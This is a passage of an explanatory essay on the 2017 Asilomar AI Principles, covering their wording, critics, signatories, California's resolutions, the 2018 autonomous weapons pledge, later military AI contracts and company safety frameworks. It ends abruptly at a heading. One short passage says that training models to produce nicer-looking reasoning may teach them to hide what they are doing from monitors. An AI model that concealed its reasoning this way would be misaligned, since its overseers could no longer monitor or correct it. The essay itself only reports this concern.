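Principles 1 to 5, headed "Research Issues", cover the purpose and funding of AI research, contact with policymakers, and cooperation among developers. Principles 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", cover safety, explanations for failures and court decisions, privacy, human control, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. Principles 19 to 23, "Longer-term Issues", are about very capable AI. They refer to existential risk and superintelligence, neither of which the 2015 letter mentioned.

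The drafters used "must" in only three principles (nos. 13, 21 and 22) and "should" in all the others except no. 9. That principle describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, with a responsibility to shape those implications. This is the closest the drafters came to holding developers responsible, but "stakeholders" is a weak word for it, since the public has a stake too.

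The principles also rarely specified who should act. The table covers eight of them from the official text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Principle | Who should act | Qualifying or undefined words |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Research Funding | Not stated | "beneficial use"; no amount given |
| 5. Race Avoidance | "Teams developing AI systems" | "safety standards" |
| 10. Value Alignment | Not stated | "highly autonomous", "human values" |
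| 18. AI Arms Race | Not stated | "lethal autonomous weapons" |
| 19. Capability Caution | "We" | "no consensus", "strong assumptions" |
| 21. Risks | Not stated | "commensurate with their expected impact" |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Not stated | "designed to", "rapidly", "strict" |
| 23. Common Good | Not stated | "in the service of", "widely shared" |

### Funding and racing: nos. 2 and 5

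Principle 2 states that investment in AI should be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial use. Its examples of such research include making systems robust, updating the legal system and preserving people's sense of purpose. It doesn't specify who should provide the funding or how much. A company that spent a billion dollars on computers and a thousand on legal research would therefore comply with the wording, and a company that funded no research itself could arguably comply by pointing to someone else's grants.

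Principle 5 reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It is the only principle in which the drafters told developers to do something, and "actively" makes it stronger. The weak point is "safety standards", because advanced AI had no agreed standards in 2017, so nobody could say for certain when a team had cut a corner. The drafters also didn't say what a careful team should do if its rivals refuse to cooperate.

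In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) collected reactions to principle 5. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought the principle would be difficult to police except through people accepting it. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called cutting corners selfish, because a developer who does so raises the risk to everybody for private gain. Conn also quoted Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor that raced alone would crush them.

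Greene's explanation leaves out an important case. A developer that fully agrees with principle 5 may still race, for the public's sake, if it thinks its rivals are reckless. Altman proposed OpenAI because he thought someone other than Google should get to advanced AI first.

### Values and weapons: nos. 10 and 18

Under principle 10, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that people can be assured the systems' goals and behaviour will match human values for as long as they run. A system that merely happened to behave well would not meet this standard, because its designers would also need grounds for expecting it to continue. Nobody could provide that assurance for very capable systems in 2017, so a literal reading of the principle rules out building them until somebody can.

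No. 6, on safety, calls for systems to be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible". No. 10 has no such escape clause, but it covers only "highly autonomous" systems, and a developer can always argue that its system isn't autonomous enough to count. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, told the Future of Life Institute that no. 10 should also apply to systems that work closely with people and leave the final decision to them.

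Principle 18, titled "AI Arms Race", reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Despite its title, it does not address competition between laboratories. It also does not ban such weapons, since a country could build them without entering an arms race.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, shared the hope behind Principle 18 but couldn't see how anyone would apply it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he pointed out that a race has at least two sides, and that each can insist it is only making its weapons more accurate and that the race would end if the other side relaxed.

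### Limits and risks: nos. 19 and 21

Under principle 19, we should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took this as a reason to plan for the most capable AI possible, much as cryptographers assume the worst about an attacker. He thought nothing would be lost if AI turned out weaker.

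Weld also agreed with the sentence, but his reason was that scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions about anything. The sentence still bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman general intelligence was coming very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs, and about terrorists programming an AI to kill people. Both men signed. Because of the threshold, no. 19 was a principle that a sceptic and someone preparing for superintelligence could both support without agreeing on what to do next.

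Weld's suspicion was reasonable. The drafters warned against assuming that AI has limits but not against assuming that it has none, so the wording favors one side. Yampolskiy's reply overlooks that money and attention spent on the worst case can't go to the problems that worried Weld.

Under principle 21, people "must" plan for and reduce AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to "their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe close to zero can therefore accept the principle and do almost nothing about that risk.

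How much effort a tiny risk deserves depends on whom one counts. Lin gave the example of a 0.000001% chance, or one in 100 million, of a disaster affecting everyone in the world. If the disaster would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives. If it would also prevent 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future people from ever living, the expected loss is 100 million lives. The first figure might justify a small research grant and the second an enormous programme, and the drafters gave no guidance on which to use. Lin worried that very large numbers would "break the math", and thought people would first have to settle what "commensurate" meant.

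### Self-improvement and superintelligence: nos. 22 and 23

No. 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves repeatedly in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It therefore allows recursive self-improvement under conditions, but does not define "strict" or specify who checks. The words "designed to" limit the principle significantly, because they seem to exclude a system that finds a way to improve itself without anyone intending it. It is also unclear whether no. 22 applies when human researchers use AI to help build its successor, which is how self-improvement has begun in practice.

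Under principle 23, the most ambitious, people should develop superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals, and to benefit everyone rather than a single country or organisation. The word "only" makes this close to a ban on developing it for any other purpose. But the principle doesn't restrict who builds or owns superintelligence, so one company could develop it alone, in secret and for profit, and still maintain that everyone would benefit.

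Lin thought it was good to have principle 23 in writing, but expected trouble over whose ethics to follow, since everyone would recommend their own. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who did not sign, had the same objection to principles 10 and 11, because people have conflicting interests and disagree about values.

### Supporting, signing and being listed

The 90% figure describes the conference survey as a whole, and outsiders can't tell how Altman, Hassabis or any other participant voted on a particular principle.

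Signing was a separate step. FLI put the finished list online, where anyone could sign it, including people who had never been to Asilomar. Each signer endorsed the 23 principles as a set. Weld said he was "a little bit torn" because he had concerns about the wording of many principles and thought some mattered much more than others. He signed because he agreed with the spirit of the list.

FLI then divided the signatories into "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers". Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever are among the researchers, while Musk and Altman are among the others. The headings reflect signers' occupations and don't make any endorsement weaker. As co-chairs of OpenAI, Musk and Altman probably had more influence over whether it cooperated with rivals than most of the researchers had over whether their own employers did.

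The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to interviews about the text with 15 people, including Weld and Lin. None of the five signatories is among the 15, so there is no comparable record of how they understood what they signed.

### The release date and the 5,720 signatures

FLI released the principles in January 2017. Its account of the drafting is dated 18 January. GeekWire reported later that month that more than 800 people had signed, and CSER mentioned the signatures on 31 January. The official page gives its publication date as 11 August 2017, but FLI had already presented the principles in its newsletter of 2 February, so the August date probably comes from a later change to the website.

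The official page also has two signature counts. The figure at the top is 5,720, while an older count further down lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, a total of 3,542. The California Legislature's *ACR 96*, a resolution introduced in June 2023, breaks the higher count down into 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, so researchers make up about 31% of the signatories.

The total on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) list of open letters was still 5,720 in 2026. Either hardly anyone has signed since mid-2023 or FLI has stopped updating the number. FLI says that for its open letters it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. These checks help show that a signature is real, but not that the signer knows anything about AI.

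### Hibbard on transparency

Hibbard was a guest in San Juan but was not invited to Asilomar. On 1 February 2017 he published his reasons for refusing to sign the principles in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). He objected that the principles required openness in only two situations. Principle 7 says people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and principle 8 says a system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent person can check. Hibbard wanted developers to tell the public what every advanced system was for and how it worked.

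Hibbard argued that advanced AI would affect people in ways too complex and subtle for them to notice. A talking assistant, for example, could gradually shift its users' political opinions on behalf of a paying client. Nobody would see any harm, so nobody would think to ask for the explanation promised in no. 7. No. 12 gives people a right to control the data they generate, but Hibbard thought this right was of little use unless they knew the purpose of the systems using their data. He also noted that developers could satisfy nos. 14 and 15, on sharing AI's benefits, by giving the unemployed subsistence payments while the owners became enormously wealthy. Somebody would have to interpret such loose wording, and without transparency the public would have to trust a technological elite to do it fairly.

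Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI. He replied that data was the main barrier to building advanced systems, citing Andrew Ng's view that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only about a year. He also argued that governments could detect secret projects by their use of electricity and computers. But at the conference, Bostrom had assumed that making a finished system safe would take six months. A one-year lead would give a developer enough time to do this, and a developer that published its methods could lose that lead.

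The reply to Hibbard is much weaker on the purpose of a system. A company can disclose what an assistant is meant to persuade people to do without revealing how to build one. The drafters could have included this kind of disclosure in the principles, though it might not have reached 90% agreement.

### Complaints about the subject and the guest list

Weld was uneasy about more than no. 19. He thought many of the principles would apply equally well to biotechnology or pesticides, and that writing them about AI implied that AI was unusually dangerous. He also expected machines to surpass people at many separate tasks long before anyone built AGI, and thought the conference had neglected the risks that would arise before AGI. He pointed out that the trading software of the firm Knight Capital was much less intelligent than AlphaGo but lost $440 million in 45 minutes, whereas AlphaGo couldn't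 hurt anyone. In his view the immediate danger depended more on what a system had the power to do than on how intelligent it was. No. 6 covers such systems, but none of the principles singles them out.

Blue and Hogan also criticised the guest list. They argued that AI was already harming disadvantaged groups and that FLI had left out the scholars who studied this, including Emily Bender, Safiya Noble, Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. As a result, they argued, FLI claimed to speak for all humanity from the viewpoint of a wealthy and mostly white group. Blue and Hogan also quoted Paul Berg, the organiser of the 1975 biology meeting, who warned that publicly funded scientists should work out the rules for a new technology with the public before corporate scientists dominate the research.

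Some of this criticism is unfair to the organisers. Gebru and Buolamwini were still graduate students in January 2017. Blue and Hogan also list the Distributed AI Research Institute as absent, but it did not open until 2021. Their figure of over 1,000 participants is several times too high. Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the industry, attended, and so did Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union, who signed the principles.

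The text nevertheless supports their main point. Neither "bias" nor "discrimination" appears in the 23 principles, although both were already well-known problems with sentencing and recruitment software. Blue and Hogan also noticed that principle 12 covers only the data people generate, not the data others collect about them.

Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021) made the opposite criticism, describing the principles as ethics for a "top-down control regime". This overstates the case, because the drafters proposed no regulator or other authority. But they did not say who would exercise the strict control that systems "must be subject to". Mind Matters expected it to come from above, while Blue and Hogan expected the industry to keep it.

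In a more philosophical critique, written in Hungarian, Gábor Olivér argues that evolution tends towards greater complexity and will not stop with today's humans, and that AI may continue it without us. He sees the principles as an attempt to keep AI development within limits that suit *Homo sapiens*. He argues that they can only give humans more time, because technological progress keeps making machines more autonomous, and that humans will have to adapt as well.

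This overstates how much the principles restrain AI, because the drafters set no limit on how capable it may become. The idea that evolution has a direction is also doubtful, since many biologists regard complexity as only one of its possible results. And extra time is very valuable to anyone who thinks, as Bostrom did, that it is the main thing needed to make AI safe.

Other signatories were modest about the list. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, called it "just a start". Lin thought norms were much better than nothing, but said that if they were the main defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

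### California's two resolutions

California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 through a concurrent resolution, ACR 215. The Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against. The resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2018), reproduces the whole list and expresses support for it as "guiding values" for AI development and policy. It records the opinion of both houses but is not law, so it created no duty for any company or state agency.

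Legislators spent little time on the resolution endorsing the principles. The hearing record in the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 51 minutes in two committees, then six on the Assembly floor and five on the Senate floor. The Future of Life Institute called the vote historic in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

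Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member who introduced the resolution, told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. After the vote, FLI added the legislature to its own list of endorsers. Legislators had relied partly on the signatories' reputations, and FLI could then cite the legislature's endorsement to attract more support.

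In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject, another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced ACR 96, a nearly identical resolution. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. The Senate sent it to its judiciary committee on 23 August but took no further action, so the resolution failed. No organisation, including FLI, had registered support or opposition. Also on 23 August, the state filed a different resolution, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), which backed the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Legislators may have thought that one statement of AI principles was enough for the year.

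The official papers also made the list sound stronger than it was. ACR 96 described the 3,923 people whom FLI had listed under "others" as "leaders in government, industry, and academia", although anyone could sign. Hoover said the principles included fairness, but the word "fair" appears only in a question about legal systems under no. 2. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the purpose was to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, but the principles contain neither the word "company" nor the word "profit".

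## What a signature committed the signatories to

None of the five signatories took on a legal duty by signing in 2015 or 2017. They made a recommendation in the 2015 letter and endorsed a list of principles in 2017. In 2018 three of the five signed a pledge, which is a promise about what the signatories themselves will or won't do. It concerned weapons that select and kill people without a human decision, which the Asilomar principles also cover. Weapons are therefore a good test of how much the wording mattered.

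### Recommendation, principle and pledge

The main verbs in the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, are "recommend" and "believe", so people who signed it were expressing an opinion. They could contradict it only by changing their minds or campaigning against the research it recommended. A laboratory head could sign the letter and then spend nothing on safety for ten years without breaking a promise.

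People who signed the Asilomar principles agreed that certain things ought to happen, but did not promise to do them. FLI's sign-up form invites them to "demonstrate your support". Some of the principles still have consequences for particular signers. Under principle 5, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis led such a team, so by signing he accepted that he should cooperate. If he had then refused every offer of cooperation, critics could fairly have called him inconsistent, though he would not have broken a promise. Under principle 18, an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", but the drafters didn't say who should avoid it, so no similar conclusion follows for any particular signer.

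A pledge is a commitment about the signer's own conduct. Musk's offer of $10 million was one. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. They said they were holding themselves to this standard because international laws on the subject did not yet exist. The promise has no end date and no exception for a signer whose rivals build the weapons first.

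| | 2015 letter | Principle 18 (2017) | Weapons pledge (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "We recommend" | "should be avoided" | "we will neither participate in nor support" |
| Who must act | Not stated | Not stated | The signer |
| What would be a breach | Almost nothing | Unclear; perhaps helping to start an arms race | Helping to develop, make, trade or use a lethal autonomous weapon |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | No appointed checker |
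| What follows a breach | Nothing | Criticism for inconsistency | Criticism for a broken promise |

### Does a founder's signature bind the company?

A chief executive can usually commit a company, but only when acting on its behalf. The 2015 and 2017 signatories gave their job titles, which identified them but did not commit their employers. Altman's signature as co-chair of OpenAI, for example, did not make OpenAI a signatory to the principles.

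FLI made this distinction explicit in 2018 by listing organisations and individuals separately. Some founders used both lists. Ryan Gariepy signed the weapons pledge personally, and so did his company, Clearpath Robotics. Musk signed only as an individual. FLI described him as the head of SpaceX and Tesla and a co-founder of OpenAI, but none of the three is among the organisations. (The "TeslaVision Corporation" on the list is not Musk's carmaker.)

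A personal promise can still affect a company if the person who made it is in charge. Musk controls his companies and can refuse a weapons contract, but Hassabis ran a laboratory inside Alphabet, Google's parent company, and could be overruled. A personal promise also applies wherever the signatory works, so Musk's pledge covers his own conduct at xAI, which he founded five years after signing. A new head of Google DeepMind would not inherit Hassabis's promise.

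### From a call for a ban to a promise

In an open letter of July 2015, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Only governments could impose such a ban, so the signers were asking others to act. Principle 18 of the Asilomar principles, from January 2017, was weaker, since it mentioned neither a ban nor governments.

In August 2017 Musk and Suleyman joined 114 other robotics and AI specialists in signing a letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. Fortune noted that the letter was more cautious than the accompanying press release, which said the group wanted an international ban. The signers warned of an arms race, but Fortune pointed out that one was arguably already under way, because several arms companies were working on autonomous weapons or the technology behind them.

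Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at an AI research conference in Stockholm. *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), an article on the US defence information site DSIAC, described the pledge as the first time these people had individually promised not to develop such weapons. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported that over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. The pledge is still open, and the Future of Life Institute now counts 5,218 signatures.

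Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk signed. DeepMind signed as an organisation, under the name "Google DeepMind". Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI are not on the printed list. Google isn't either, although Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, and dozens of its engineers signed as individuals.

DeepMind signed in 2018, before Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind in 2023. The old DeepMind could not commit its parent company, and nobody seems to have said publicly whether the merged laboratory considers itself bound. It presumably does, since the name is still on the list and the promise never expired.

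### What the pledge covers

The promise rules out "support" as well as participation, but it covers only a narrow class of weapons. According to Conn, a weapon counts only if it can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This excludes the remotely controlled drones of 2018 and systems that only defend against other weapons.

Suppose a program searches drone footage, marks a man as an enemy fighter and recommends an attack. If an officer has to approve the attack, the pledge does not cover the weapon, even if the officer spends ten seconds on each decision and almost never refuses. The signers did not specify how much thought a human must give to each decision. If the army later removes the approval step, the same program becomes part of a lethal autonomous weapon, and its maker may not find out.

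"Support" is also harder to apply now than in 2018, when most AI systems did one job. A company that built a program to recognise tanks could guess how its customer would use it. A general language model can write emails, plan supply routes or help to control drones, and its maker sells the same model for all three. To be sure of keeping the promise, a signer would need a contract that forbade using the model to help control drones, and a way to check that the customer complied.

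### Google drops its weapons rule

Google's own rule on weapons went further than FLI's pledge in one respect, because it applied whether or not a human controlled the weapon. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of AI principles. These included a pledge not to pursue certain applications, among them weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

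According to Time magazine, when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They argued that such work conflicted with Google's AI principles.

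In February 2025 Google replaced the list of forbidden applications with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, defended the new version in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

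Withdrawing Google's rule against weapons did not break Hassabis's 2018 pledge, because it is not the same as helping to build a weapon. But the rule had been the main company-wide protection for his personal promise. Without it, the pledge depended on what Google agreed with each customer. His argument about competition may be a good one, since a democracy that refuses to build these weapons could lose a war to a dictatorship that has them, but the pledge makes no exception for that case.

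### Military work in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI was the first to loosen its rules. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept one on developing weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on defending against drones, work of a kind that FLI's definition leaves out. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI prototypes for combat and administration. A month later it announced contracts worth up to the same amount with Google, xAI and Anthropic. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an AI service for its staff, starting with Google's Gemini models.

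These contracts alone do not show that anyone broke the pledge. Soldiers can use a chatbot to summarise a manual, and the amounts are maximums rather than actual payments.

By February 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to stop using its products. On 27 February, Tegmark responded that people's safety and rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked legislators to turn such limits into law.

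A company that accepts any lawful use has not excluded lethal autonomous weapons, because American law does not prohibit them. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every target.

Just after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and said it would not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was narrower. It ruled out independent control of such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it adds no limit where they don't. Still, OpenAI, whose leaders had not signed FLI's pledge, now had a limit in a contract, which has more legal force than the pledge.

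Axios reported that xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to similar terms. Its contract reportedly stated that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful military decisions. DeepMind, which makes Gemini, signed the pledge as an organisation. Whether the contract is compatible with that pledge depends on what "appropriate" means. The pledge would be satisfied if an officer approved each attack, but not if the officer only switched on the weapon.

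Musk's position is the most awkward. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX, which had just bought xAI, was competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms of autonomous drones that follow spoken commands. It is unclear from public reports whether such a swarm could choose people to kill without a human decision. If it could, helping to build it would break Musk's promise, and he could not blame a parent company. If a person must approve each attack, he could compete without breaking the promise as worded.

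None of this clearly breaches principle 18. Each company can argue that it is helping its country avoid losing an arms race, not starting one. Altman and Sutskever endorsed that principle but did not make the later pledge, so the case against them is much weaker.

### Words in place of law

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher, argued against relying on such texts in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which Mittelstadt argued work because doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a long professional tradition, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and licensing bodies and courts that can punish them. AI developers lack most of this, and many work for companies that have duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles could hide deep disagreement about what they require.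 FLI's 90% threshold would likely produce the same result.

Other critics thought the principles did harm, besides doing too little good. "Ethics washing" means using talk of ethics to look responsible and so make politicians less likely to regulate. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in 2019 about the European Union's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He had been assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and their allies in the group got the red lines replaced with milder "critical concerns".

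Some experimental evidence suggests that reading principles has little effect. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from their work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, and found no effect on their answers compared with a control group. But the dilemmas were hypothetical and nobody stood to lose a customer or a reputation, so the experiment is better evidence about private reflection than about public promises.

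The ethics-washing charge is hard to prove against FLI itself. FLI has repeatedly asked for binding rules, including in the pledge, whose signers call on governments to pass laws against these weapons. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, Aguirre (2023) urged Congress to regulate advanced AI immediately. FLI did not intend its texts to delay regulation, though a company could still use them that way.

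### A standard to cite

Defenders of voluntary texts argue that signing makes the consequences of bad behavior worse, even if it doesn't change anyone's character. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global AI experts sign agreement aimed at avoiding dangers of artificial intelligence*, Bengio thought the pledge could shift public opinion by shaming developers of autonomous weapons. He told the Guardian that this had worked with landmines, which American companies stopped making even though the United States never joined the treaty against them. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because most countries did join that treaty, and there is no equivalent for autonomous weapons.

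The consequences of breaking a promise also affect who makes it. Suppose 60 of 100 laboratory heads intend to behave well and 40 do not. If neither signing nor breaking the promise has any consequences, all 100 may sign, and an outsider learns nothing from a signature because the chance that a signer means it is still 60%. If breaking a clear promise would be embarrassing enough to put off half of the 40, then 80 sign, 60 of whom mean it, and the chance rises to 75%. Vague principles are closer to the first case, and the weapons pledge is closer to the second. This may be why Altman and others signed the principles but not the pledge, though they may simply have missed the pledge or disagreed with it.

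Staff can also use a published standard to argue their case inside a company. Google wrote its 2018 rule under pressure from employees, and DeepMind's staff cited it six years later. They did not get what they asked for, and Google abolished the rule within a year. A company can withdraw a voluntary standard when the staff's argument becomes inconvenient, but withdrawing it does at least attract attention.

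Lawyers call standards that nobody can enforce in court "soft law". Soft law is flexible and quick to make: researchers can agree on a principle in a weekend, while a treaty may take ten years. It can also supply language for firmer rules. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines an AI system in terms very close to those the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in a non-binding text. That text came from governments, which could also legislate. The Asilomar principles have had much less visible influence on law.

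In a 2021 study, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that only about 30% publicly described any means of enforcement or implementation. They recommended adding such means, for example by having outsiders check compliance, rather than dismissing soft law. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since begun grading AI companies on safety, a similar kind of outside check. In December 2025 it reported that the companies' practices fell short of their public commitments. Five leading companies answered its survey for the first time that year. Sceptics of soft law can cite the poor results, while defenders can cite the survey responses, since companies that felt no pressure would have had little reason to reply.

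On weapons, the sceptics have the stronger case so far. Neither Google's rule nor the 2018 pledge kept the signers' companies out of military AI, and the firmest limits in 2026 came from companies' negotiations with a customer. But unlike principle 18, the pledge gave the public a definite promise by Musk, Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind to compare with what they do.

### Courts, regulators and shareholders

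No court, regulator or shareholder is known to have relied on the five men's signatures on the 2015 letter, the principles or the weapons pledge.

Musk based his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman on what he said he had been promised about OpenAI's charitable purpose, not on anything he and Altman signed for FLI. A jury ruled against him in May 2026, Fortune reported.

A shareholder who sued a company for violating the principles would probably lose too. In January 2017, a federal appeals court in California ruled against Hewlett-Packard investors who argued that the company had misled them by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it. The court held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and not a statement of fact that investors can rely on. The Asilomar principles are vaguer than most company codes, and the companies did not sign them.

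Regulators have a somewhat better tool, since the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, including by breaking a public promise that mattered to them. It could much more easily bring a case over a company's published rule about its own products than over a founder's signature on a general principle. DeepMind's pledge falls between the two because the organisation itself signed, but a regulator would still have to show that customers had relied on it.

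California's two resolutions on the Asilomar AI Principles don't bind the signatories, because neither has legal force. The 2023 resolution failed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but that was the date the legislative session ended.

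## Racing and safety spending by the signatories' companies

The Asilomar principles are not enforceable in court, but readers can compare them with what the signatories' companies have done. These companies are OpenAI (Altman), Google DeepMind (Hassabis and Legg), xAI (Musk) and Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever). Under principle 2, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Under principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principle 5 concerns how developers behave during a race, so it does not address some critics' claim that founding these laboratories started one.

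### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The signers wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused to pause. They cited the Asilomar principles and complained that developers were in an "out-of-control race" instead of following them. More than 30,000 people signed.

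Of the five signatories, only Musk signed the letter. He had registered xAI as a company in Nevada earlier that month. It had no model near GPT-4's level, so a pause would have held back his competitors while he hired staff. He announced xAI in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, but added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. In May he, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No laboratory is known to have paused because of FLI's letter.

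Refusing to pause did not clearly go against principle 5, which is about cooperating on safety standards, not stopping development. But those who signed the call for a pause wanted it so that developers could agree on such standards, and anyone who refused should have offered the others an alternative.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that the letter had been premature. As Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei thought researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the models of 2023 because they were too weak, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a good argument against expecting much from six months of experiments, but a weaker one against agreeing on rules early, since that doesn't require a dangerous model to study.

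### What the companies have done together

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research on the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI did not. The members compare testing methods and have set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers, partly with philanthropists' money. In 2025 they agreed to tell one another about security weaknesses and threats.

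In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models for dangerous behaviour, the best example of the cooperation that principle 5 describes. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that year researchers from several competing laboratories, including Legg, also urged developers to keep this reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Training a model to produce nicer-looking reasoning may only teach it to hide what it is doing.

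This is real cooperation between companies that compete for the same customers and staff. But none of it obliges a company to delay a release, and a developer has the most to gain from cutting corners when doing so allows an earlier release.

### The Seoul commitments and how they weakened

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. Safe Superintelligence was not among them because it was not founded until the following month. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the level they had set.

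These promises supplied some of the "safety standards" that principle 5 had left undefined, although each company wrote its own. All three of the signatories' companies that signed the promises have published frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies, the three are still putting their frameworks into practice, though Google DeepMind told FLI in the accompanying survey that it had already done so.

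DeepMind's framework has become less demanding with each major revision. In the first version, the company wrote that if a model reached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development". In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold. The third version and the April 2026 update contain no such commitment. This is hard to reconcile with the promise DeepMind signed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't control, unless the company still considers itself bound by that promise.

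OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models it rated medium risk or lower after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, the clause lets the least careful developer influence OpenAI's standards, which principle 5 calls on developers to prevent by cooperating.

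xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. FLI's reviewers found that it named nobody with the authority to stop a release, and described its thresholds as "effectively non-binding".

### Short tests and late reports

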